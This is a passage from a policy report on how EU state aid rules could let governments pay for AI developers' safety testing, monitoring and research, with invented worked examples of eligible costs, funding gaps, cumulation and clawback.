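The courts developed the concept of operating aid, which the treaty does not mention. In *Siemens v Commission* (1995), a case about the Brussels region's support for Siemens' Belgian subsidiary, the lower EU court defined it as aid that relieves a company of expenses it would normally have to bear in its day-to-day management or usual activities. The Court of Justice used nearly the same definition in *Germany v Commission* (2000), a case about a tax break for people who invested in small companies in eastern Germany. Both courts held that operating aid in principle distorts competition.

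The Commission's regional aid guidelines, which apply until the end of 2027, define operating aid more concretely as aid that reduces a company's current expenditure, such as staff, materials, contracted services, energy, maintenance and rent. Safety salaries and rented compute fit this definition closely. The guidelines allow operating aid only in limited circumstances, for instance to offset the extra costs of doing business in the EU's most remote territories or to prevent people from leaving very thinly populated areas. A developer in Paris or Munich could not receive operating aid under these guidelines.

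The economic reason for the presumption is that investment aid can at least bring about something new, such as a factory that the company would otherwise have built elsewhere or not at all, while aid for wages that a company already pays may do no more than leave it with extra cash. The company can use that cash to cut prices, hire a competitor's engineers or train a larger model. The aid can also keep it going while a more efficient competitor without aid loses business.

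This reasoning applies only partly to safety work. If a developer would have hired 100 testers anyway, a subsidy for their salaries frees its own money for other uses. A subsidy that led it to hire another 50 might give it little commercial benefit, because testers do not make the model cheaper or more capable. But a grant for the whole team's salaries covers both groups, and the courts' definition does not distinguish between them.

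The Commission can approve operating aid. In *Austria v Commission* (2018), Austria challenged British support for the Hinkley Point C nuclear power station, which included a guaranteed electricity price for 35 years. The General Court, the EU's lower court, held that the Commission could approve either investment aid or operating aid if it met the treaty's conditions. The Court of Justice dismissed Austria's appeal in 2020. A government that wants to cover running costs therefore needs a specific legal route, and the routes differ greatly in how much aid they allow.

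### Sums too small to count

The simplest route is to keep payments small enough to fall outside the definition of state aid. Under the Commission's de minimis regulation, which runs until the end of 2030, a company may receive up to €300,000 from one member state over any three years. The regulation treats sums this small as having no real effect on competition or trade, so the government does not have to notify the Commission of them. The company can spend the money on routine testing, monitoring or almost anything else.

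All companies under common control count as one recipient, so a developer cannot multiply the allowance by setting up subsidiaries. It could in theory collect the full sum from each of the 27 member states, or €8.1 million over three years. It could expect €100,000 a year from a single government, which might not pay for one experienced safety researcher. The same ceiling would cover the 100,000 chip-hours in the example above, or about four days on 1,000 chips.

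This amount could help a two-person company that tests other developers' models, but for a frontier developer it is negligible compared with the nearly $2 billion a year assumed earlier for Anthropic's safety compute.

### Research projects

Larger sums are available for research under the General Block Exemption Regulation. The European Commission's *Public consultation on the draft for a new General Block Exemption Regulation* (2026) describes the regulation's purpose as letting governments grant aid quickly if they meet conditions that limit distortions of competition. Aid that meets those conditions needs no notification or individual approval.

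The current version sets a maximum rate for each category of research. Fundamental research seeks new knowledge with no direct commercial use in view. Industrial research seeks new knowledge or skills for developing new products and services or significantly improving existing ones. Experimental development uses existing knowledge to design and try out something new or improved. The table gives the rates in the 2023 version, the last major revision, as a percentage of qualifying costs.

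| Category of research | Basic rate | Large company that shares its results widely | Small company that shares its results widely | Largest award per company and project without notification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamental research | 100% | 100% | 100% | €55 million |
| Industrial research | 50% | 65% | 80% | €35 million |
| Experimental development | 25% | 40% | 60% | €25 million |

State aid can cover 50 percent of the cost of a feasibility study for a research project, or more if the company is small or medium-sized. Other bonuses apply to companies that work with a university or with partners in another member state, and to projects in poorer regions.

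Wages qualify for the time that researchers, technicians and support staff spend on the project. A company that owns its chips can include their depreciation for the hours the project uses them. Rented compute can qualify as a service bought for the project or as an operating expense that arises directly from it. So the regulation allows a government to pay costs that recur every month, as long as they belong to a research project.

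Suppose a large developer plans a three-year project on detecting deception in its models, with €12 million in wages and €28 million in compute. If the project is industrial research, a government can pay up to €20 million, or €26 million if the company shares the results widely. If it is experimental development, those limits fall to €10 million and €16 million. The government would not need to notify the European Commission of any of these sums. Because the classification can change the grant by €10 million, the company and the ministry both have to take care over how the application describes the work.

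The bonus for sharing results could be a problem for safety research that is dangerous to publish. Companies can earn it by publishing their findings or releasing free software. A developer could do this with a new method for reading a model's internal signals, but would have good reason to keep secret a study of how to get round a filter against biological weapons. It would then lose 15 percentage points of support unless it qualified for the bonus in some other way.

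### Where research stops

The definition of experimental development is the most important boundary for running costs. It includes prototypes, pilots and testing in realistic conditions where the main aim is to improve a product whose design is not yet largely settled. It excludes routine or periodic changes to existing products, services and other operations, even if they are improvements. The 2023 revision named artificial intelligence and cybersecurity among the fields the research definitions cover, so a developer would not have to argue that software counts.

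The work that led to Anthropic's two-stage classifier would probably qualify as research, since nobody knew beforehand whether a first check that used little compute would catch enough attacks. Running the classifier on every customer's requests would not qualify. Retraining it each time somebody finds a new jailbreak looks very much like a periodic change to an existing service, though inventing a new defence could count as research.

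Evaluations are harder to classify. Designing a test for an ability that nobody has measured before produces new knowledge. Early tests of a half-trained model may qualify as part of its development, because the results can still change the design. A standard set of tests repeated before each release mainly shows whether a finished product is fit to sell. The same employee might do all three kinds of testing in one week, on the same chips.

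For difficult cases, the Commission refers to the *Frascati Manual*, the OECD's guide to measuring research. According to the manual, research must be novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic, and possible for others to reproduce or use. It excludes routine tests and work done to enforce standards, but accepts further research on technical problems that appear after a product goes on sale. A team investigating why a deployed model deceived its users could therefore be doing research, but staff who read flagged conversations every day could not.

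A developer would need records that separate these activities. Anthropic treats its compute as one shared resource, so a ministry could not pay half the cost of its safety research until the company could reliably assign chip-hours to projects. A developer would also have to apply before starting the work, because aid must have an incentive effect.

### Limits on who can benefit

The block exemption, *Commission Regulation (EU) No 651/2014* (2014), contains several other limits that could affect an AI safety scheme. For example, a research scheme with an average annual budget above €150 million in one member state loses the exemption after six months unless the Commission has assessed its evaluation plan and agreed to a longer period. A government could probably run a useful research programme within that budget, but it couldn't cover safety costs as large as those assumed for Anthropic.

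A government also cannot reserve the money for national companies. The regulation excludes aid that depends on having a headquarters in the country, although the government may require an office or branch there at the time of payment. A French scheme meant for Mistral, a developer based in Paris, would therefore have to accept an application from an American competitor with an office in France. The exemption also does not cover aid that obliges companies to use domestic goods or services, such as compute vouchers that they could redeem only with a national cloud provider.

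Companies "in difficulty" are mostly excluded, and AI developers can meet that definition without being close to collapse. For a limited company, the main test is whether accumulated losses, minus any reserves, exceed half of the capital that shareholders paid in. If shareholders put in €10 billion and the company has since lost €6 billion, with no reserves, it is in difficulty. Investors may be willing to fund these losses because they expect large profits later. A large company is also in difficulty if, for two years, its debts have exceeded 7.5 times its equity and its interest payments have exceeded its earnings before tax and some other deductions.

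Both cash losses and accounting losses can count in the first test. Most of Anthropic's net loss in the first half of 2026 was the accounting charge on its convertible notes. A company in that position might fail the test before the notes convert into shares and pass it afterward, because the conversion adds to its capital. The rule is meant to stop governments from propping up failing companies, but it can exclude fast-growing developers that depend on investors, while profitable developers that need no help remain eligible.

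### What applies in 2027

The current block exemption expires on 31 December 2026, and in late November it was unclear whether its successor would be ready in time. The European Commission consulted on a draft from 25 February to 23 April 2026 and planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year, with effect from 1 January 2027. On 28 October, The Guild, an association of research universities, was still asking for changes to the draft in *Universities call for smarter State aid rules to strengthen Europe’s innovation capacity* (2026). The Legal 500 reported on 27 November that the Commission expected the new regulation to enter into force in "early 2027".

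If the successor takes effect on 1 January, governments will have to use its rates and definitions for new research schemes. The rates in the table are a good guide to aid granted in 2026, but governments budgeting for 2027 should not assume they will stay the same.

If the successor is late, there could be a gap between the two regulations. The current regulation gives schemes that already rely on it another six months after it expires, so most existing research schemes could continue until 30 June 2027. A government starting a new AI safety scheme during the gap would have to notify the Commission of it. The Commission could also extend the current regulation, as it did in 2020 and 2023.

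The draft would help some younger developers. The Guild welcomed its separate category for innovative enterprises and supported measures that would let such companies keep receiving research aid through early financial problems. According to Lexxion's legal commentary *The Draft New GBER*, the draft also allows some aid for digital technology at small mid-caps, which are companies slightly too large to count as small or medium-sized. The Commission is also revising its guidelines on aid to rescue and restructure failing companies. In *Further state aid reforms in full swing* (2026), the law firm Noerr expects the two reforms to significantly affect which public funding governments can offer. Daily monitoring of a finished model would still not count as research under any of these changes.

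### Support for small firms

The current block exemption gives small and medium-sized companies further options. To qualify, a company must have fewer than 250 employees and either annual sales of at most €50 million or total assets of at most €43 million. Anthropic is far too large, but many companies that test models or build monitoring tools would qualify.

Innovation aid can pay half the cost of obtaining patents or of borrowing highly qualified staff from a university or a large company. The borrowed staff must work on research or innovation in a newly created role, so a firm cannot use them to replace its ordinary testers. The aid can also pay for advice and support services, including cloud storage, laboratories, testing and certification. The rate for these services can rise to 100 percent if the total stays within €220,000 over three years.

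This comes closer to covering routine safety work than the research rules do, because it explicitly mentions testing. But the services must help the firm develop better products, processes or services. A start-up could use the money to have an outside laboratory test its new monitoring tool, but not to pay indefinitely for the staff who operate the tool.

Start-up aid is more flexible. A government can give a small unlisted company up to €500,000 in its first five years, or €1 million if the company counts as innovative, without tying the money to particular costs, so the company may spend it on wages for routine testing. The European Commission also exempts start-up schemes from the ban on aid to companies in difficulty, as long as the schemes do not treat those companies better than others. Of all the exemptions for larger sums, this one fits running costs best, but it excludes older companies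 and every frontier developer of Anthropic's size.

### Important European projects

Article 107(3)(b) of the treaty allows aid for an "important project of common European interest". Governments use this provision for joint projects too large or risky for one country. Under the Commission's 2021 guidance, at least four member states must normally take part, and the benefits must reach beyond the companies and countries that receive the money. The companies must also contribute substantially themselves. The aid can cover the whole funding gap, which is the amount by which the project's expected costs exceed its expected income, with the income discounted because it comes later.

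In December 2023, the Commission accepted a project in a related field. It allowed seven member states to spend up to €1.2 billion on research and early deployment for cloud computing and edge computing, which processes data close to where people use it. A shared European effort to develop monitoring methods for AI agents could take a similar form, with several developers and research institutes working on different parts.

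These projects can cover some running costs when companies move from a pilot to the first industrial use of a new technology, provided the costs are linked to an important research component. A first large trial of a new monitoring system might qualify while engineers were still learning from the results. Mass production and ordinary commercial activity do not qualify, so the support would have to end when the system became a normal part of the service. Each project also needs Commission approval, so this route would suit a few large research efforts but not a company's monthly testing budget.

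### Approval under the treaty itself

Article 107(3)(c) gives the Commission its broadest power to approve aid. It covers aid that helps an economic activity develop, provided the aid does not harm trade to an extent contrary to the common interest. The Commission has written guidelines for common uses such as research and clean energy, but a government can also ask it to assess an unusual measure directly under the treaty. The Commission used Article 107(3)(c) to approve aid for Hinkley Point C.

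Of the routes open to large companies, only this one might cover routine testing and monitoring on a large scale. The government would have to show that the money led to work the developer would not otherwise do, the amount was no higher than necessary, and the benefits outweighed the harm to competitors. It would also have to name the economic activity that the aid helped to develop. "Trustworthy AI services" might qualify, but a grant towards one company's existing monitoring would be a weak example of aid that develops such an activity. The government's case would look stronger if every developer could apply and the money covered only testing beyond what the law requires.

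The Commission accepts support for running costs when it considers the reason strong enough. In 2019, it approved a €10 million annual subsidy for the development subsidiary of Invest-NL, the Dutch national promotional bank. In November 2026, it allowed the payments to continue until 2032, according to The Brussels Times' *EU okays €960m Dutch state aid to tackle market failures in key sectors* (2026). This is evidence that the Commission can approve a recurring subsidy more than once. But Invest-NL exists to provide finance where private investors do not, while a frontier developer competes directly with other companies.

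Temporary rules for the economic effects of the Middle East crisis also let governments pay up to 70 percent of the extra fuel and fertiliser costs that the crisis causes for farmers, fishing businesses and some transport companies. The Brussels Times reports that the Commission extended these rules to 30 June 2027 (*EU eases state aid rules until 2027 as fuel costs squeeze key*, 2026). By the time of the extension, the Commission had approved 36 measures from 14 member states, with an estimated budget of more than €3.7 billion including later changes.

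Governments still had to notify the Commission of each measure, but clear rules allowed it to approve them quickly. The Commission could approve AI safety subsidies just as quickly if it published guidelines on which tests qualify and how much of their cost a government may pay. But the economic case is different, because farmers faced a sudden price rise that they had not caused and that might reverse, while a developer's monitoring costs come from the product it chose to sell and will continue as long as it sells that product.

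### Paying for a public service

A government can pay a company to provide a service that the public needs and the market does not supply adequately. The payment is not state aid if it meets the four conditions that the Court of Justice set out in *Altmark* (2003). The company must have a clearly defined public service obligation. The government must decide in advance how the payment will be calculated, and it may pay no more than the cost of the service plus a reasonable profit. It must also either choose the provider through a suitable public tender or base the payment on the costs of a typical, well-run company.

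A developer that tests its own model would struggle to meet the first condition. The test protects the public, but it is also part of making a product, like a car manufacturer's crash test. An independent laboratory that had to test any developer's model on equal terms and publish its findings would have a better claim. Governments have wide discretion to define public services, and the Commission can object only to a manifest error. However, it does not accept obligations for services that companies already provide satisfactorily under normal market conditions.

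Routine work would qualify, because a public service usually consists of doing the same thing every day. The fourth condition is harder for developers to meet. A government can hold a tender for independent testing, but outsiders cannot compete to monitor a company's internal systems if the company won't give them access. Without a tender, the government would need to know what a typical, well-run developer spends on monitoring. No frontier developer publishes its spending on this, so officials would have nothing to compare the company's costs with.

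Payments that fail only the fourth condition may still avoid notification. *European Commission adopts new SGEI decision on public service compensation*, a summary by the law firm CMS, reports that the Commission revised its exemption for public service payments on 18 December 2025 and raised the thresholds for notification. The new decision took effect in January 2026. It also widens the duty to publish details of payments and clarifies what counts as a reasonable profit, according to CMS's *European Commission adopts new SGEI decision declaring compatibility of public service compensation*. Smaller payments fall under a separate de minimis ceiling of €750,000 over three years, which might cover a modest contract with an independent tester.

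### Tasks that belong to the state

Some work falls outside state aid law because it is not an economic activity, even when a private company does it. In *Diego Calì* (1997), the Court of Justice held that a company monitoring the port of Genoa for pollution on behalf of the port authority was not acting as an undertaking, because protecting the environment in this way was an essential function of the state. The ships paid for the service through a charge, so a task can be a state function even when taxpayers don't fund it.

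Airport security is the best-known example. The Commission's aviation guidelines treat policing, customs and the protection of aircraft from attack as normal state responsibilities, so a government can pay for an airport's passenger-screening guards and scanners every year without granting state aid. Help with an airport's ordinary operating losses does count as aid. The Commission will allow it for certain regional airports until 4 April 2027, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission extends by 3 years possibility for Member States to support*.

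The comparison with AI is attractive because some safety work also protects the public from deliberate attack. Guards who search for bombs and classifiers meant to detect people trying to build them both have to work every day, and both protect many people who never use the service. If governments could treat such a classifier as a form of policing, they could pay its full running cost with no end date.

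The comparison with aviation security does not hold for most of a developer's safety work. EU aviation law expressly lets each government decide how much the state, airports, airlines or passengers should pay for security. EU law has no similar provision for AI, and the AI Act places safety duties on developers. Monitoring customers for dangerous requests is therefore closer to checking bank customers for money laundering, which banks do at their own expense even though the public benefits.

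The argument is stronger for work that a developer does only to help a public authority, such as maintaining a secure connection through which a government institute runs its own tests on an unreleased model, or helping the police trace an attack. A government could more plausibly treat these tasks as its own and refund their cost. As under the aviation rules, the payment would not be allowed to exceed the cost of the state's task or support the company's commercial business, and the government could not pay one company for work that others in the same position have to fund themselves.

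## What counts as an extra cost of safety, and how is the aid capped?

A government that can legally give safety aid still has to decide how much of a developer's safety costs it may pay. The European Commission does not appear to have published a method for AI safety. The nearest detailed model is its *Guidelines on State aid for climate, environmental protection and energy 2022* (2022), which explain how to calculate support for companies that pollute less than they otherwise would. The comparison is reasonable because pollution, like AI risk, mostly harms people outside the company. But the guidelines do not cover AI, so a developer could not rely on them.

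The guidelines also fit running costs poorly. For pollution other than greenhouse gases, they count only the extra cost of an investment, such as a cleaner furnace, and not the cost of operating it. There are exceptions. For example, aid for collecting and sorting waste can cover operating costs if companies compete for it. The EU's research exemption is more generous because it applies its percentages to a project's whole qualifying cost. The extra-cost method would therefore matter most for routine testing and monitoring, which the research exemption doesn't cover.

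### From the whole bill to the permitted aid

The calculation starts with the counterfactual, meaning what the company would have done without the aid. It must be credible and reflect what managers were considering at the time, so board papers, risk assessments and internal business plans from that period are good evidence. The European Commission does not accept a counterfactual in which a company keeps polluting in the long term. A ministry should be equally sceptical of a developer that claims it would otherwise sell a frontier model for years without monitoring it.

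The counterfactual may be a cheaper or later version of the same thing. Under the guidelines, a government can compare clean equipment with a dirtier alternative, with keeping the old equipment running, or with replacing it later. Suppose a monitoring system costs €5 million a year, and a developer that would have introduced it in two years starts now because of the aid. The extra cost is that of the two additional years of monitoring, about €10 million, however long the system runs after that.

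Aid must also have an incentive effect, meaning that it leads the company to do something it would otherwise not do, or would do on a smaller scale or differently. The company must normally apply before it starts the work, which is awkward for a safety team that already exists. But the guidelines allow that aid to a plant already in operation can have an incentive effect if it leads the company to run the plant in a cleaner way instead of a cheaper one.

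Monitoring AI agents is a close parallel. In the earlier invented example, checking every session costs the company 10 percent of its agents' bill. If it would otherwise check a tenth of the sessions, at 1 percent of the bill, the extra cost of checking them all is 9 percent.

The funder then excludes the cost of whatever the law requires. Aid for meeting a mandatory EU standard has, in principle, no incentive effect. The guidelines make an exception if the company completes the investment at least 18 months before the standard takes effect. They also let governments help companies meet national rules stricter than EU ones, so as not to discourage countries from setting such rules.

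The next step is to exclude the cost of work that the company would do voluntarily. Competitors' behaviour is useful evidence of what that work includes. If companies already carry out similar projects on market terms, the Commission presumes that the market is working and asks the government for further proof that aid is necessary. Frontier developers already pay for their own classifiers and pre-release evaluations, so a government would face this presumption for most routine safety work.

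Savings and revenue reduce the remaining extra cost. For example, a monitoring system might prevent expensive incidents, or the developer might sell it to other companies. For recycling and similar investments, the Commission assumes that a project that pays for itself in under five years needs no aid, unless the government can show otherwise. The research behind Anthropic's two-stage classifier might well fail this test, because it cut the added compute so sharply that the savings could quickly repay the cost of the research.

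The last step is to cap the aid, and one method is to set a maximum aid intensity, which is the aid as a percentage of eligible costs before tax. For pollution other than greenhouse gases, the basic limit is 40 percent of the extra costs. Medium-sized companies can receive 10 percentage points more and small ones 20, with bonuses for poorer regions. Projects can receive a further 10 points if they are new to their industry in the EU, are expected to bring a much larger environmental benefit than normal progress would, and carry a clear risk of failure. A large company with such a project could receive 50 percent.

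Another method is to calculate the funding gap. The government estimates the project's costs and revenues over its lifetime, does the same for what the company would do without aid, and takes the difference, discounting later sums at the company's cost of capital. Aid can cover the whole gap. If the government uses this method to exceed the normal percentage, it must check afterwards whether its assumptions were right and have a way to take money back (clawback).

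Competitive bidding can replace these calculations, because companies competing for a limited budget have a reason to ask for no more than they need. The guidelines require enough bidders for real competition, with some expected to receive no aid. That would be hard with only a handful of frontier developers, but bidding could work for independent testing firms.

The percentage method fits in one line. Let *T* be the total safety bill, *L* the part the law requires, *A* the further work the company would do anyway, and *r* the aid intensity:

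maximum aid = *r* × (*T* − *L* − *A*)

Work that the law requires and the company would have done anyway counts only in *L*, so the funder does not subtract it twice. If the extra work brings the company savings and revenue totalling *R*, the funding gap for a single year is *T* − *L* − *A* − *R*.

### What the AI Act already requires

The EU's AI Act places safety duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". These are models so capable that they could seriously affect public health, safety, security or fundamental rights on a large scale. Under the AI Act's *Article 55*, which has applied since 2 August 2025, their developers must do four things:

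- test the model with methods that reflect the state of the art, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level
- track serious incidents and report them to the authorities without undue delay
- give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate protection against cyberattack.

A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley, and postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that the package did not change these four.

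The four duties touch nearly every running cost of safety except long-term research. But "state of the art" and "adequate" do not specify a number of testers or chip-hours, so a ministry could not determine *L* from the Act. The best guide is a voluntary code that the Commission released in July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the code's safety chapter the clearest account yet of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. Developers can show that they comply by following the code or by other adequate means.

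Because the code is voluntary, a measure in it is not automatically a legal requirement. But a company's signature is good evidence that it planned to carry out the measure anyway, so the cost falls under *A* instead of *L*, and the company still cannot claim it. The European Commission accepts in its *General FAQ* that signatories may need time to put measures into effect, particularly those on cybersecurity. A signatory could present a delayed measure as extra work, and a funder should refuse to pay for it.

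The legal minimum also changes over time. Suppose a subsidy pays for a new way to detect deception in models. If the method works and other developers adopt it, it may become part of the state of the art and therefore legally required. The subsidy should then stop covering its routine use. A funder would have to update its list of eligible costs regularly, probably with each new generation of models.

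Some safety work probably goes beyond the Act. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so safeguards on a model used only in a developer's own laboratories may be extra. The boundary is unclear, because Article 55 also mentions risks that arise from development. Research into controlling future systems is easier to count as extra. Signatories of the code's safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), recognise that it should encourage them to advance the state of the art, but this does not oblige a company to run any particular project.

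A developer has reasons to present the same work, such as an evaluation, to the EU's AI Office as proof of compliance and to a ministry offering a grant as work beyond what the law requires. The ministry could make the grant conditional on seeing the company's compliance documents. The EU's AI Act obliges authorities to protect confidential information, but the company can give the ministry its own copies.

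### A €50 million safety bill

Suppose a large developer plans to spend €50 million a year on safety, €30 million of it on compute and €20 million on staff. The law requires €20 million of this spending, and the company would spend another €15 million anyway. The remaining €15 million is the extra cost. All the figures are invented, including the split between compute and staff in each row of the table.

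| € million a year | Compute | Staff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole safety bill | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Legal requirement | −12 | −8 | −20 |
| Planned anyway | −8 | −7 | −15 |
| Extra cost | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Aid at 50 percent | 5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |

The company can receive €7.5 million, which is 15 percent of its total safety costs. If all of those costs were eligible, it could receive €25 million at the same rate, but the additional €17.5 million would pay for work that the law already required or the company already planned to do.

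The result depends heavily on what the company would have spent without aid. If it would really have spent €25 million beyond the legal minimum, the extra cost is only €5 million and the aid should be €2.5 million. The company therefore gets an extra 50 cents of aid for every euro of planned spending it conceals.

A 50 percent cap can also make the grant too small or too large for the work. The company must find the other €7.5 million, which it will do only if it expects at least that much benefit. If the extra work brings it no benefit, the funding gap is the full €15 million and a €7.5 million grant will not persuade it to go ahead. If the work saves it €10 million, the gap is €5 million and the grant is €2.5 million too large.

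The funding-gap method corrects for this but needs forecasts. Suppose the extra work lasts three years and costs €15 million a year, and customers pay nothing more for the safer service in the first year, €3 million in the second and €6 million in the third. The net cost is €15 million, then €12 million, then €9 million. With payments at the end of each year and a discount rate of 8 percent, the gap is

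15/1.08 + 12/1.08² + 9/1.08³ ≈ €31.3 million

Officials would have to judge whether a company's revenue forecasts were honest, because a company that wants more aid has a reason to forecast low. This would be hard in an industry where Anthropic's revenue grew about fourteenfold in a year.

### When the law requires more

A new legal duty to do safety work can reduce how much a subsidy may pay for, depending on which work the duty covers. The next table keeps the safety bill at €50 million and changes only the law. In the last column, there is no legal duty, and the company would still do €12 million worth of the €20 million of work that the law now requires.

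| € million a year | Current law | New duty covers work already planned | New duty covers work that needed aid | No legal duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal requirement | 20 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Planned anyway | 15 | 5 | 15 | 27 |
| Extra cost | 15 | 15 | 5 | 23 |
| Aid at 50 percent | 7.5 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 11.5 |
| Cost to the company | 42.5 | 42.5 | 47.5 | 38.5 |

If a company has a duty to do €10 million of safety work that it already planned, its aid stays the same, because it could not have claimed for that work anyway. The aid shrinks only if the duty covers work that the company would not have done without a subsidy. In that case, the public saves €5 million a year and the same €50 million of safety work still takes place.

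This is a good outcome for taxpayers, and it fits the polluter-pays principle. The European Commission allows environmental aid only for market failures that other policies, including regulation, leave unsolved. But a developer that expects a subsidy has one more reason to oppose a new duty, because it stands to lose €5 million in aid. A government that wants to help a favoured developer might also prefer to keep safety work voluntary so that it can keep funding it. The last column shows that with no duty at all, the company collects €4 million more for the same work.

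EU countries have limited room to do this because the AI Act sets the main duties for the whole bloc. In a country with no such law, almost all safety work beyond a company's own plans would count as extra.

### Staff who work on both safety and capability

The example assumes that somebody can tell safety work from other work, but the same project often serves both purposes. Researchers who wanted AI systems to follow human intentions helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgments of their answers. The method also made chatbots useful enough to sell. Gan notes that legitimate safety research can advance capability, and that telling the two apart is harder than detecting how much compute a company uses.

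Asking whether the company would have paid for a project without aid may therefore be more helpful than asking what the project is for. A project that makes models both safer and more profitable may be excellent safety work and still need no subsidy. If it would not go ahead without aid, its commercial value should still be deducted from the funding gap.

Staff costs raise the same problem. Suppose the extra €5 million for staff pays for 25 researchers at €200,000 each, and the company lists them all as working full-time on safety. If they spend only 60 percent of their time on it, the eligible cost falls to €3 million and the aid falls by €1 million. Public research funders commonly require time records, which can catch some of this. But researchers fill in the records themselves, often at the end of a month, and may disagree in good faith about whether an afternoon spent on a model's reasoning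 was safety research.

Wage costs are harder to calculate at frontier developers, where shares can make up much of a researcher's pay. The European Commission's block exemption defines wage cost as gross pay plus compulsory contributions such as social security, but does not mention shares. A funder would have to decide whether to count them and, at a company whose valuation is rising quickly, on what date to value them.

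### One pool of compute

Compute is easier to measure than researchers' intentions because machines can record every job. But the record shows only which chips a job used and for how long. According to research that Gan cites, a cloud provider can also tell whether a customer is training a model or running one. That does not distinguish safety research from capability research, because both involve training and running models.

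The developer would have to label each job when it starts, ideally with a project code that matches the grant application. An auditor could then check a sample of labels against the jobs' software and results. This would be a large change for a company that treats its chips as a single shared resource, and staff in a hurry may enter any project code the system accepts.

A chip-hour isn't a standard unit either. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD without disclosing the share of each. One chip may do several times as much work in an hour as another, so the meter needs a conversion table. The funder must also decide who pays for idle chips. If a fifth of a company's capacity stands unused, spreading its cost over the hours that staff do use raises the cost of each hour by 25 percent. Safety projects should bear only their share of that increase.

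### What an hour on the company's own chips costs

Suppose the €10 million of extra compute in the example is 5 million chip-hours at €2 each, which is what the chips, buildings and electricity cost the developer. A commercial provider would charge €3 per chip-hour. If the developer uses the market price in its application, the cost of the extra compute rises to €15 million, the total extra cost to €20 million and the aid to €10 million, which is €2.5 million more aid for the same amount of compute.

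Actual cost is the better basis for the subsidy, although a developer could object that each hour of safety work also costs it sales when compute is scarce. Lost sales are difficult to verify, and a subsidy that replaced them would pay the company for products it did not sell.

Rented compute comes with an invoice showing its price, but a company may pay several prices at once, as Anthropic did with its short-notice rentals. A developer could then assign its most expensive hours to the subsidised project. Charging each project the average price of all the company's compute in that quarter would prevent this.

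Suppliers are not always independent, either. Amazon and Google both invest in Anthropic and sell it compute, Hindustan Times reports. An investor could in theory charge a high price for subsidised compute hours and return the excess through a discount on something else. There is no evidence that either company has done so. Tax authorities have long dealt with the same risk by asking what unrelated companies would have charged, but officials may struggle to find a comparable sale for the newest chips.

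### Promises as evidence of the counterfactual

A funder might treat AI companies' public safety commitments as evidence of what they would do without aid. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's share prospectus that the company will accept embedded evaluators (outside testers working inside the company) whatever its competitors do, but will slow its development only if the whole industry does. On that reading, the cost of hosting the evaluators belongs in *A*, and a subsidy should not cover it. The cost of slowing down when competitors do not would be extra, though it is mostly lost revenue rather than a running cost.

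A prospectus is fairly strong evidence because a company can be liable to investors for misleading statements in it. Other promises are weaker evidence. If a funder had taken OpenAI's 20 percent compute pledge at face value, it would probably have refused aid for safety work that was not otherwise happening.

Subtracting promised spending from a company's claim also penalises companies that make promises. Suppose two developers would each spend €15 million beyond the legal minimum, but only one has announced it. A funder who relies on announcements would subtract €15 million from the claim of the company that announced its plans and nothing from the other's. At a 50 percent subsidy rate, the silent company would receive €7.5 million more, and other developers would learn to keep quiet about their plans.

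Approved budgets and records of past compute use are better evidence than announcements, as long as they date from before the company knew about the subsidy. Even these go out of date quickly, because a developer may revise its plans several times in a year.

### Several subsidies for one cost

A company may ask more than one public body to pay for the same work, which EU law calls cumulation of aid. The European Commission's environmental guidelines allow it, provided the total stays within the maximum aid and does not overcompensate the company. In the example, if a regional government provided free compute worth €2 million for the extra work, the ministry would have to cut its grant from €7.5 million to €5.5 million. Small sums otherwise exempt from state aid control also count towards the limit.

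The guidelines also require governments to prevent overcompensation when they combine state aid with grants that EU institutions manage centrally. Suppose the ministry pays €7.5 million and an EU research programme pays €6 million towards the same €15 million cost. The company pays the remaining €1.5 million. But if the work also saves the company €3 million, its net extra cost is €12 million, and it makes a profit of €1.5 million from the €13.5 million in public money.

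Tax credits are easy to overlook. A general research credit may not count towards the legal limit, but it still lowers the company's costs. A developer with one worldwide safety team could also claim the same salaries in several countries. The funder should require the company to declare all public support, including support from outside the EU, and have auditors check the declaration against the company's accounts.

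### Audits, lump sums and clawback

Auditors can confirm that the company paid its staff, that the chips ran, and that nobody charged the same invoice to two grants. They are less able to judge whether a project was safety research, because that would require technical experts with access to confidential work. The experts who best understand a frontier developer's research often work for its competitors or used to work for the developer.

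A funder can avoid some of this checking by paying lump sums. Horizon Europe, for example, normally adds a flat 25 percent to most direct costs to cover overheads, so researchers don't have to calculate their share of a building's heating costs. An AI safety scheme could pay a fixed amount for each completed evaluation or each hour of monitoring. Companies would then benefit from finding cheaper methods, but also from choosing the cheapest work that qualifies, such as many simple tests instead of one difficult one. Fixed amounts also go out of date quickly, as the sharp fall in the cost of Anthropic's classifiers shows.

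Clawback lets the funder correct its estimates afterwards. If the developer in the example spends only €9 million on the extra work, it is entitled to €4.5 million and must return €3 million. The guidelines envisage clawback where costs and revenues are very uncertain and the company knows much more than the government does. Both conditions fit AI safety well.

The same rules require that the company keep an incentive to reduce its costs. Suppose the developer finds a way to do all the extra work for €10 million instead of €15 million. If aid covers 50 percent of the extra cost, it falls from €7.5 million to €5 million, and the developer keeps half of the €5 million saving. Under a funding-gap scheme that covers the whole extra cost, the developer would lose all of the saving to full clawback and so have no financial reason to look for it. Letting the developer keep a fixed share would solve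 this at some cost to taxpayers.

Clawback works for errors that show up in the accounts, such as lower spending or higher revenue than the company forecast. An error in the counterfactual does not show up there, because officials can count the tests run during a subsidised year but cannot observe how many the company would have run without the money.

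## How do time limits and declining schedules work?

A government can keep paying capped annual aid indefinitely, so a scheme meant to prevent lasting dependence also needs an end date. The scheme can lower the aid in steps until then. The European Commission once had exact rules of this kind for some environmental running costs, and they show how a similar limit on AI safety aid might work.

### The five-year rule for environmental aid

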